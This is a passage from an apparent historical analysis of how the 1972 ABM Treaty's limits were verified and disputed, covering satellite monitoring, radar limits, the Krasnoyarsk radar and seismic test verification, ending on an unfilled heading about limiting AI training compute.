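The treaty's negotiators needed limits that each government could check from a distance, because Moscow would not accept foreign inspectors at its missile sites. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) traces how this refusal affected successive agreements. The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that each side could watch for with its own equipment. The ABM Treaty, and the interim agreement on offensive missiles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed with it, relied solely on national technical means. The two countries did not agree to inspect each other's missile bases until their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

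### What a government could see in 1972

Satellites provided most of the evidence for verification. American photographic satellites still recorded on film and dropped it to earth in capsules, so analysts saw a site days or weeks after the camera passed over, and only if the sky had been clear. This was enough to monitor anything large that stayed in one place. A missile site needs roads, excavations, concrete and power lines, so analysts with a series of photographs could follow the work from the first clearing of the ground. They could measure a building and count launchers, but they couldn't see through a roof or tell what the builders meant to do with the finished site.

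Other instruments supplied some of what the cameras missed. Radars on land and on ships measured the speed and course of missiles in flight. Listening posts recorded telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test, which analysts could use to work out how much the missile could carry. A radar has to transmit to work, so a distant receiver can sometimes pick up its signals. In the 1960s, American engineers used reflections off the moon to record signals from a large Soviet radar of the type NATO called Hen House.

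Intentions were harder to establish. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes a CIA memorandum of August 1970 on the defences around Moscow. The analysts were confident that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans there, but could say only that it had probably done so because its planners had realised a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system.

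A line of Soviet missile sites that Americans named after Tallinn, in Estonia, was harder to interpret. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, describes it as a second missile defence. Some officials thought so in the 1960s, but most intelligence analysts, looking at the same photographs, came to believe that the missiles were for shooting down aircraft.

Some weapons were almost impossible to count from outside. Both countries were working on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each one at a different target. The warheads sit under the nose cone, where satellites can't see them, and Nitze was certain that technicians could change the number on a missile in six hours. The 1972 agreements didn't limit MIRVs, and both countries later deployed them in large numbers. Poor visibility was only part of the reason. The United States was also ahead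 in the technology, and Nitze told Nixon in March 1970 that the country needed it. Some Americans involved in the talks thought a ban on test flights could have been checked from a distance. Still, ABM systems were easier to watch than most weapons, and anyone who uses the treaty as a precedent has to allow for that.

### Spying by agreement

Satellite photography was a form of espionage, and the US government did not publicly admit to it until 1978. The negotiators therefore wrote "national technical means" in the treaty instead of "satellite". In Article XII, each government agrees to use these means to check on the other, in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law". Each also promises "not to interfere" with the other's means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

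The Department of State (1972), explaining the treaty to President Nixon, gave a satellite in orbit as its example of what the two governments could no longer interfere with. This was a considerable concession, because a camera that photographs radars also photographs airfields and submarine yards. In practice, each side agreed to tolerate a great deal of spying that had nothing to do with missile defence. The reference to international law limited the concession by excluding spy planes over Soviet territory, such as the U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in 1960.

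The promise about concealment made the photographs more informative. If a government covered a new radar with a shed, the other side could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission about the shed itself, whatever was inside. However, Article XII does not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so if Soviet engineers had always worked on a certain kind of missile under a roof, they could continue. The word "deliberate" also leaves room for argument, because an analyst has to judge a motive from a photograph.

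### Sites, launchers and interceptors

Article III forbids all ABM deployments except those it lists, which made compliance easier to check from outside. An analyst who found a single ABM launcher outside the permitted areas had found a violation, and did not need to work out how many others there were or what they protected.

The original treaty made exceptions for two circular areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometres. One had to be centred on the national capital, and the other had to contain silos for intercontinental missiles. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which the negotiators attached to the treaty, also required the centres to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the areas could not merge into a regional defence. These limits all concerned location, which is easy to check in satellite photographs.

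Within each area a country could have up to 100 launchers and up to 100 interceptors "at launch sites". Fixed launchers are easy to count from above, but interceptors are not, because a factory can make extra ones and store them in a warehouse. The limit also did not apply to missiles stored away from the launch sites. The negotiators therefore restricted what launchers could do. Article V bans launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time, as well as automatic and semi-automatic systems for reloading them quickly. An attack would be over in well under an hour, so spare interceptors would be of little use without a fast way to load them. The two sides also agreed not to build interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. That rule was harder to check, for the same reason that MIRVs were, and observers would have had to rely mainly on test flights.

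Observers also did not have to work out whether equipment was operational, because under Article II launchers, interceptors and radars counted against the limits whether they were working, under construction, in testing, under repair or mothballed. If only working equipment had counted, a government could have built a large system and claimed that it was not yet switched on.

These limits fitted what each country already had. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow, and the United States could finish its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, though it had to abandon one it had started near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Neither had begun work on its other permitted area when a 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each, and Congress had already refused to pay for the second American area. The cut still made checking simpler, because any second area was now a violation.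 The protocol let each side dismantle its site and move to the other kind of area once, after giving notice in one of a series of set years.

Test ranges were exempt from the limits on deployment areas, but each country could have no more than 15 ABM launchers at its ranges. In April 1972 the American delegation named the current ranges to avoid misunderstanding about which ones counted. They were White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation replied that each country could already identify the other's ranges with its own national means of monitoring.

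### Mobile systems and laboratory research

A limit based on location works only for systems that stay in place. A launcher on a truck needs little site preparation, can leave before the next satellite passes, and may be kept in a garage most of the time. Ships, aircraft and satellites could carry a defence far outside any permitted area. Article V therefore bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. If it had banned only deployment, a country could have legally perfected a mobile system and then built hundreds faster than anyone could respond. Banning development and testing also gave observers something to look for, such as a test interceptor flying from a ship or a prototype radar on wheels.

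The two sides took nearly a year to agree on what "mobile" meant. On 5 May 1971 the American delegation said it understood the ban to rule out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent fixed type, and asked whether the Soviet side agreed. It asked again the following January. The Soviet delegation replied on 13 April 1972 that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".

The treaty did not restrict research. Satellites could not detect scientists working on a new sensor in a laboratory, so neither side could have verified a ban. The Americans understood development to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, and the Soviet negotiators seemed to accept this, but the two sides never wrote down an agreed definition. Both governments also wanted to continue their research. Laird and Packard had insisted on a treaty that preserved American technology,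 so research would probably have stayed legal even if it could have been monitored.

Future weapons posed a different problem, because nobody knew what they would look like from above. Burr's documents show that the negotiators struggled for months over lasers and other futuristic systems. They eventually defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. If someone invented a substitute for one of these using "other physical principles", the two governments would have to discuss limits on it and amend the treaty. According to the Department of State, neither could deploy such a device in the meantime.

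### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The argument over the Tallinn line showed how an air defence could undermine a limit on missile defence. The Soviet Union had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles. If engineers could upgrade them to hit warheads, the country would have a nationwide ABM system without building any new sites. Each side promised in Article VI not to give its non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode".

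An anti-aircraft missile's ability to hit a warhead depends mostly on electronics and software that satellites cannot detect, but tests are much easier to observe. Generals have little reason to rely on a missile to stop warheads if they have never seen it hit anything like one, so a ban on tests achieves part of what a ban on the ability itself would.

The treaty does not define "tested in an ABM mode", but the American delegation gave its interpretation on 7 April 1972. A launcher would count as tested in this way if it fired an ABM interceptor. A missile would count if it flew against a target that moved like a strategic missile, if its flight was part of a test of ABM equipment at the same range, or if it flew too high for a test against aircraft. A radar would count if it took measurements of such a target during re-entry, or alongside an ABM test. Tracking radars and listening posts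 can record a missile's height and course, and the place and time of a test.

These signs were well chosen, but only the United States had stated them. The delegations signed the treaty without a joint definition, and the two governments did not agree on one until 1978. The American statement also exempted radars used for range safety and instrumentation. An observer who detected an anti-aircraft radar operating during an ABM test would have had to decide whether the other side was testing the radar's ability to track warheads or using it for range safety.

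### Why radars mattered most

An ABM system of the 1970s could not work without radars, which found the incoming warheads and guided the interceptors to them. The most useful kind was the phased array, which had a flat face, steered its beam electronically and could follow many objects at once. Older radars had to turn the whole antenna. At a National Security Council meeting in November 1969, Nitze warned that unless the United States could control the radar networks, it could not be confident about launchers either.

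The worry was that the Soviet Union might build large radars first, call them air traffic control, and add the interceptors later. Article I therefore bans both a nationwide defence and a "base" for one. According to the Department of State, a "base" includes radars that could support such a defence, even if a government built them for another purpose.

The treaty based its radar rules for each permitted site on the equipment there. Around its capital, a country could have any number of ABM radars, of any power, in up to six circular complexes, each no more than three kilometres across. An observer of Moscow therefore mainly needed to check the radars' positions. (The Soviet Union could also keep the older, mechanically steered radars it already had around Moscow.) At its missile field, a country could put radars anywhere in the area, but it could have only two large phased arrays, comparable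 to the two at Grand Forks, and 18 smaller radars, so an observer of Grand Forks needed to count the radars and judge their size.

Early-warning radars were harder to limit. Both governments wanted them because they give notice of an attack, but a radar that can detect a warhead thousands of kilometres away might also help to shoot it down. The treaty allowed new ones only "along the periphery" of a country's territory and "oriented outward". A radar placed this way can detect approaching missiles but can't track them over the interior, where interceptors would need its help most. It is also easier for an enemy to destroy because it is near the border. The face of a phased-array radar is fixed to a building, so a photograph shows where it is and which way it points. Existing radars, including the Hen Houses, were exempt. The Americans disliked this exemption, and warned in July 1970 that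 they would treat any increase in the anti-aircraft missiles defending those radars as inconsistent with an agreement.

For phased-array radars with other purposes, the two sides set a limit on "potential", which they defined in the agreed statements as

potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres)

and which could not exceed three million. Mean power is the average over time, including the silences between pulses. A radar that transmits at one million watts for 5 per cent of the time has a mean power of 50,000 watts, or 50 kilowatts. If its antenna has an area of 60 square metres, which is a square a little under eight metres on a side, its potential is 50,000 × 60 = 3,000,000. This is exactly at the limit and therefore legal. At 51 kilowatts the same radar would break the rule. A radar with half the power and twice the antenna, 25 kilowatts over 120 square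 metres, would be legal again.

The negotiators multiplied power by antenna area because the two contribute equally to a radar's ability to search a given part of the sky in a given time. Doubling the power doubles the energy that reaches a target, and doubling the antenna's area doubles the amount of the echo that it catches. (A larger antenna also makes a narrower, more intense beam, but the beam then has more directions to cover and less time for each, and these two effects cancel.) The pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, and the echo weakens with the square again on the way back. Search range therefore grows only with the fourth root of the radar's potential, the product of power and area, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the potential. A ceiling on potential limits search range whatever combination of power and antenna area the engineers choose.

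An analyst can measure a radar's antenna in a photograph but has to estimate its power from intercepted signals or the size of its electricity supply. For very large radars, the power estimate is almost unnecessary. A circular antenna 30 metres across has an area of about 700 square metres, so it would reach the treaty's limit on power multiplied by antenna area at a mean power of only about 4.2 kilowatts. Nobody would build such an expensive antenna for so weak a transmitter. Uncertainty about power matters mainly for radars close to the limit, which would add least to an illegal defence.

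The figure of three million was the agreed potential of an American radar, the Missile Site Radar, which was the smaller of the two large radars at Grand Forks. The wording, that its potential "is considered for purposes of the Treaty" to be three million, suggests a convenient convention more than a measurement. The Department of State assured Nixon that the limit would not affect any other radars the United States was planning. The negotiators probably chose a number that was technically sensible and did not interfere with American plans.

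The limit exempts radars used to track objects in space or as national technical means. These exceptions depend on a radar's purpose, which is much harder to see than its size. The Soviet government later relied on the space-tracking exception to defend its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

### Years of warning

Large radars were also the slowest part of an ABM system to build. The United States finished the Grand Forks site in 1975, about six years after the Senate voted to fund it. A big phased array needs a large building, a power plant and thousands of antenna elements, and most of the construction happens in the open. Factories can make interceptors indoors, and crews can install launchers comparatively quickly.

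The limits on radars gave each side time to respond to a breakout by the other, and without that time, counting launchers would have been much less useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country needs five years to build the radars for a nationwide defence and one year to install the interceptors, and that it can do both at the same time. If satellites detect the first radar a year after work begins, the other side has four years to respond, perhaps by adding missiles or decoys. If the treaty had limited interceptors and launchers but not radars, the country could have built all the radars legally, waited, and then installed the interceptors in a year. The other side would have had less than a year of warning instead of four.

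This advantage depended on the technology of 1972. Soviet engineers were already developing two smaller radars, which NATO called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, that they could have put up faster than older radars. By the late 1980s, American designers planned to use infrared sensors for part of the large radars' work. Verifiers who monitor the component that takes longest to build have to change their approach when engineers find a way to do without it.

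### Who devised the rules

The American and Soviet delegations negotiated most of the rules over two and a half years of talks in Helsinki and Vienna. Kissinger was also negotiating in secret with Ambassador Dobrynin, but Burr concludes from the documents that the delegations worked out the ABM Treaty "article by article, word by word", and that occasional secret messages could not have replaced this work.

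The American delegates under Gerard Smith included Harold Brown, a physicist who had directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and Nitze, who represented the Defense Department. Nitze was a former investment banker and secretary of the navy with no scientific training, and he surrounded himself with younger specialists such as T. K. Jones, James Woolsey and James Wade. Another adviser, William Van Cleave, was a professor of international relations on leave in the office of the secretary of defense, according to the Senate hearings published as *International Negotiation*. The Soviet military experts included Yuriy Lebedev. In an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he remembers a basic trust between the delegations and a gradual realisation that ABM deployment was the main problem. Nitze expected the Soviet delegation to seek the worst possible result for the United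 States. The two views are hard to reconcile, but nobody had to decide which man was right, because each side could check the limits for itself.

Nitze argued for limits on missile defence even though he rejected McNamara's theory of assured destruction and had lobbied the Senate for Safeguard in 1969, with the help of three of Wohlstetter's graduate students. He thought the system would be useful to bargain with, and he doubted that Congress would ever pay for nuclear-armed interceptors around an American city. In early 1970 he urged the administration to propose either a complete ban or two sites a side, one for the capital and one for a distant missile field. The two governments eventually signed the second arrangement.

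Nitze's main partner on the radar limits was Aleksandr Shchukin, the radio scientist who had challenged Timerbaev in 1966. The two men discussed radars in private, alongside the formal sessions. Shchukin had spent his career on radio waves and knew what a radar with a given power and antenna could do. Nitze knew which Soviet radars worried the Pentagon and had specialists to check the calculations. Such conversations let each side learn what the other might accept before either made a formal proposal.

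Neither man belonged to the group that Adler credits with the idea of the treaty, and both had supported missile defences. They shared a notion of validity by Haas's criteria, since the formula for a radar's potential is the same in Moscow and Washington. But there is little sign that they shared the arms controllers' beliefs about deterrence. They did not need to for this part of the work, because once their governments wanted a limit, the two men had to agree only on what a radar could do and how someone else could determine that.

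Technical conversations could also make an agreement less likely. Nitze had once favoured a ban on MIRVs. He later said he had changed his mind because the United States had come to rely on the technology, and because a Soviet counterpart had explained to him how easily one side could replace multiple warheads with single ones just before inspectors arrived. The explanation may well have been technically sound, but it also supported Moscow's opposition to inspections.

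In Washington, proposals went through the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that Kissinger chaired. Its members came from the departments and agencies with a stake in the talks, and technical officials such as Carl Duckett, the CIA's head of science and technology, also took part. The panel was originally meant to assess, for each proposed limit, what American intelligence could detect, how the Soviet Union might cheat, and whether the United States would have time to respond. It soon became a place to argue about policy in general. At a meeting in June 1970, for example, Packard and Smith raised concerns about policy rather than verification. Packard complained that defending only the capitals was not useful for the United States, and Smith thought that raising a complete ban would "confuse negotiations".

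The panel gave the experts direct access to decision-makers, but it also let Kissinger control which questions they answered. He was suspicious of his own delegation and worried that it might take credit for an agreement away from Nixon. Technical advice had little influence on some of the treaty's limits. For example, the American proposals included sites to protect missile fields, although Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for them.

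The second premise of the argument, that technical knowledge shaped the limits, therefore holds up well. But most of the credit belongs to the two governments' own experts, who wrote the radar rules, rather than to the scientists who had campaigned against missile defence. The government experts had access to secret intelligence about what satellites could detect, and they knew which of their own side's radars any formula would have to allow.

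## Who checked compliance and how disputes were settled

Experts can advise a government on which treaty limits make sense, collect evidence of what the other side is doing, or judge whether that evidence amounts to a violation. The scientists who argued against missile defences in the 1960s were advisers. Once the ABM Treaty was in force, intelligence agencies collected the evidence, and officials and politicians judged it.

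Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner for compliance talks from 1973 to 1976, described how the United States judged Soviet compliance in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). (SALT I was the round of talks that produced the 1972 agreements.) Intelligence analysts reported what the Soviet Union had built or tested, and officials at the "policy level" decided whether it was a violation. When something looked suspicious, a working group from several departments studied it and made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise it with Moscow. The system had plenty of technical experts, including Graybeal, who had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and spacecraft before he helped negotiate the treaty. But these experts worked for the government, and a university physicist without a security clearance could not see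 the intelligence photographs.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under Article XIII, the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers. The commission had no neutral members and no power to issue rulings, so a dispute ended only when the two governments agreed or one of them dropped its complaint. The commission considered questions of compliance and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", which let one side ask about a new building without accusing the other of cheating. It also wrote the procedures for dismantling surplus equipment.

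The commission met in private, and its rules barred it from publishing its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, thought this made the talks franker. If every question had reached the newspapers, outsiders would have assumed that someone had broken the treaty. Privacy also helped protect intelligence sources. A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to advise on what it could safely reveal, and Graybeal believed that Soviet uncertainty about what the Americans could see deterred cheating. The drawback was that the public had to take officials' word that the system worked.

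Most of the early disputes ended quietly. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile fields. If the silos had held missiles, they would have broken the interim agreement on offensive weapons. Soviet representatives said they were launch-control centres, further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in 1977. The Soviet Union complained about the prefabricated shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during building work. The United States said the shelters only kept the weather out, but it cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979.

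Another dispute arose because the negotiators had not settled which sites counted as ABM test ranges. In 1972 the American delegation drew up a list, which the Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor corrected. The Kamchatka peninsula was not on the list, but an ABM radar was installed there in October 1975. The Soviet Union said that Kamchatka had been a test range all along, and the presence of an older radar made this plausible. The two sides agreed that the Soviet Union had two ABM test ranges and could add others only by agreement.

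The dispute over air-defence radars was more serious because it concerned the treaty's ban on testing other equipment "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile system, was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down at an ABM test range. Soviet engineers might have been using the radar to measure the tests precisely, or learning to use it against warheads. When the United States raised the matter, Soviet representatives denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and added that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. The activity stopped a short time later, as the United States had wanted, although the Soviet Union had not admitted a violation.

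On 1 November 1978 the commissioners initialled a joint definition. A radar now counted as tested in an ABM mode if it guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding one. This was narrower than the interpretation the Americans had announced in 1972, because tracking alone was not enough. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) recorded, among other points, that a missile that merely passed through a radar's field of view did not count as tracked. To prevent this ambiguity, each side agreed in a further understanding (Standing Consultative Commission, 1985) not to launch strategic missiles towards an ABM test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. Observers then had to establish only whether the radar was switched on, rather than what it was doing.

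Even so, the American government complained in 1990 that Soviet air-defence radars had "probably" violated the treaty. It based the complaint on its own 1972 interpretation and acknowledged that it knew of no violation of the 1978 definition. Graybeal had warned the senators that unilateral statements would not bind the Soviet Union. He also thought that too precise a definition could let the other side design its equipment around it.

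### How much certainty is enough

American officials aimed for "adequate" verification, which meant detecting any violation large enough to matter early enough to respond, because no government could be sure of detecting every violation. For example, US officials could not rule out that the SA-5 radar tests were the start of an attempt to turn the system into a missile defence. But the Soviet Union would have needed many more tests, of a different kind, and visible changes to other parts of the system, so the United States would have had time to react.

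Large violations are also easier to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites have a 5 per cent chance each year of spotting any one hidden launcher. A country that hides a single launcher will probably get away with it. If it hides 60, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them escape is 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent. The other side therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and one would be enough to prove a violation. (The chances would not be independent if the country had found one very good way of hiding them all.)

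Graybeal told the senators that what counted as adequate verification depended partly on their view of deterrence. Someone who thinks a few surviving missiles will deter an attack can tolerate considerable doubt about the other side's forces, while someone who thinks deterrence is fragile will want to check every detail.

Critics of arms control wanted more than adequate verification. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, claimed in 1985 that the commission had failed to resolve any significant issue and called it "an Orwellian memory-hole". That was unfair to its record in the 1970s, though most of the disputes it had settled did not require either government to give up anything expensive. A dispute over a large, half-built radar was harder to settle.

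### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a very large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, work had been under way for several years, and the radar was not due to operate until 1987. The satellites were therefore slow to find the site, but they still found it about four years before the radar could have been used.

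The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. When the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission in autumn 1983, Soviet representatives said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted anywhere.

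The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions Reagan approved for a 1988 review of the treaty, contains the American reply. The radar's face pointed at the horizon, where missiles first appear, instead of up towards satellites. It resembled radars that the Soviets had described as early-warning radars, and it filled a major gap in their warning network. Few satellites would pass through its view, and the Soviet Union had better radars for watching them. Establishing all this required experts who understood radars, but not access to the site.

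Outside experts were more doubtful. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control, said the dispute was about how to interpret Soviet intent and thought that few, if any, of the alleged violations could be proved. The Federation was too generous to the Soviets about the Krasnoyarsk radar. In an internal note of December 1986, now available from George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inland, but the Soviet government kept defending it for almost three more years.

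In September 1987 the Soviet government let US congressmen and technical specialists spend four hours at the site. They found two unfinished buildings with no working radar equipment inside. They also saw ordinary windows, poor construction and no protection against the effects of nuclear explosions, which made the radar an unlikely choice for directing interceptors in a nuclear war. The delegation announced that there was no violation "at this time", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). But according to Asia Times, the visitors concluded in their written report that the radar was probably for early warning and broke the letter of the treaty but not its spirit.

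The visit helped to answer the military question of whether the Soviet Union was building the base for a nationwide defence, but it hardly affected the legal question, because an early-warning radar was illegal in that place even if it could never guide an interceptor. The Soviet Union most likely chose the site to save money, since covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in the far northeast, far from any major transport route.

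Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halted construction in October 1987, but the United States wanted the buildings destroyed. It could have declared a "material breach", a violation serious enough to give the other party a legal right to suspend or end a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. At the treaty review in August 1988, the American delegation had orders to avoid technical discussions and press for demolition.

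The Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, admitted over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review records that he suggested baffles to restrict its beam and later proposed that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space. His American counterpart, William Burns, turned him down. Washington objected that a finished building would let the Soviet Union install a working radar quickly, which the treaty's radar limits were meant to prevent. Karpov also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed demolition, and he asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way. The review ended without agreement.

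In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that a month later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation. Demolition had still not begun in February 1990, but it began later.

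More than six years passed between the first photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet agreement to dismantle it. The delay did little harm, because construction stopped after four years and an unfinished radar cannot track anything. The monitoring worked, and the American government was right that the radar was illegal, though its fears of a nationwide defence look exaggerated. The Soviet Union gave way when its leaders wanted better relations with Washington more than the radar, and neither the evidence nor the commission forced it to. A government with different priorities might have finished the radar.

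### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union also complained about radars. The United States already had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England when the treaty was signed, and the treaty let it keep them. In the 1980s the United States began to replace them with large phased arrays. The new Thule radar began operating in 1987, and construction at Fylingdales started two years later.

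The United States described its radar work in Greenland and England as modernisation. The Soviet Union argued that these were new radars, of a type the treaty restricted, and that neither site was on the edge of American territory. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work on its radar at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both projects. The United States refused, and its 1988 instructions ruled out any such trade.

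Nobody disputed the facts about the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales, but the Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about whether it allowed them. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, thought the radars were probably violations, as did Raymond Garthoff and the delegation's legal adviser, John Rhinelander. On a scale from 0 for full compliance to 100 for the clearest possible violation, Rhinelander put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70. Graybeal defended both. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit the two sites. This may have reassured the Soviets about the radars' capabilities, but it could not settle whether the treaty allowed them.

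### The argument over new technologies

A bigger legal dispute began in October 1985, when the Reagan administration announced that the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based ABM systems covered only the technologies of 1972. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme that followed Reagan's 1983 proposal, included work on lasers and other weapons in space.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the new reading on the treaty's definition of an ABM system, which he took to cover only interceptors, launchers and radars. The treaty's agreed statement on future systems helped his case because it referred to systems that might be "created", and nobody can create a weapon without developing it. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* similarly argues that the negotiators permitted the development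 of advanced systems because they expected it.

The evidence for the older reading is much stronger. In 1971 Garthoff proposed putting "currently" before that list of components, after reminding Soviet negotiators that there could be future systems. Graybeal asked Karpov that year whether the ban on mobile and space-based systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. In 1972 Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, told the Senate in writing that the ban applied to lasers in space. The word "created" in the agreed statement made sense without Sofaer's reading, because the treaty allowed both countries to develop and test new technologies at fixed sites on land. Nitze was the only American negotiator to support Sofaer, and he had defended the older reading as recently as May 1985.

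Starting in 1987, Congress settled the practical question by refusing to fund tests that went beyond the older reading. The administration never withdrew its own interpretation, but said it kept its tests within the traditional limits. The evidence in this dispute was the treaty text and records of the negotiations, not satellite data, and lawyers and former negotiators were best qualified to interpret it.

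### The end of the treaty

By the 1990s the two governments were arguing about where to draw the line between defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, and defences against strategic ones. In 1997 they agreed on a line for slower interceptors. For faster ones, each country still had to decide for itself whether its systems complied, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains.

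President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because the United States wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and Bush cited threats from terrorists and "rogue states" rather than from Russia. The United States would have wanted these defences even if it had been certain of Russian compliance, so verification could not have removed its reason for leaving.

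### When scientists took the measurements

Scientists from outside government eventually collected evidence themselves, but on nuclear tests rather than missile defences. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it when the scientists collected their evidence, partly because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately and suspected that some had exceeded the limit.

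The difficulty lay in turning the size of a seismic signal into the size of an explosion. Seismologists use a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock. Hard, cold rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried waves better than the rock under Nevada, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal. If an analyst uses a value of *a* that is 0.3 too low, the estimate of log₁₀(yield) will be 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4 too high, which multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of 250. Measurements made close to the site could reduce this error.

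On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the council, came up with the project, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, was his main Soviet partner. That July, American seismologists placed their first instruments near Semipalatinsk. The council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put more sensitive instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect explosions of a few tons. The first year would cost the council about $2.4 million.

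The aim was to show that problems with verification need not prevent a complete test ban. The Reagan administration did not want such a ban and preferred to improve verification of the 150-kiloton limit. It would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites unless they also watched a Nevada test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring yields. CORRTEX uses a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet side replied that the seismologists were the wrong delegation for such a demonstration.

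The scientists had shown that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near one of its most secret sites. The council reported that this influenced the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to stop paying for all but the smallest American tests, though the measure did not become law. *Советско-американский проект* ("Soviet-American Project"), a Russian history by Amramina and Pilipenko, goes further and presents the project as proof that scientists can achieve what politicians cannot. That claim is too strong, because Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1985 and was campaigning for a ban, so the scientists were offering him something he already wanted. His halt to testing also meant that there were no Soviet explosions to measure when the Americans arrived.

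The two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September, using both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. Each side could compare its methods on an explosion it had observed up close. The governments then negotiated new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty came into force in December 1990. Technical experts collected the evidence and helped make a long-stalled limit acceptable. They worked as official teams on a task both governments had approved, and the governments kept the right to judge compliance.

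### The wider nuclear record

The ABM Treaty's verification was far from the strongest in the nuclear record that Baker reviews. The best verification systems have had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This holds for each of the three kinds of agreement, which covered the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet arsenals, and nuclear tests. For American and Soviet arsenals, the best systems came with later treaties on offensive missiles, which added inspections and detailed declarations to satellite monitoring.

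This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because undiscovered violations do not appear in it and there were few known attempts to cheat. The earlier, weaker systems also had serious failures. The worst were in the inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded with new agreements that make it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspected undeclared sites, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency.

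## Whether training compute can be limited as missile radars were

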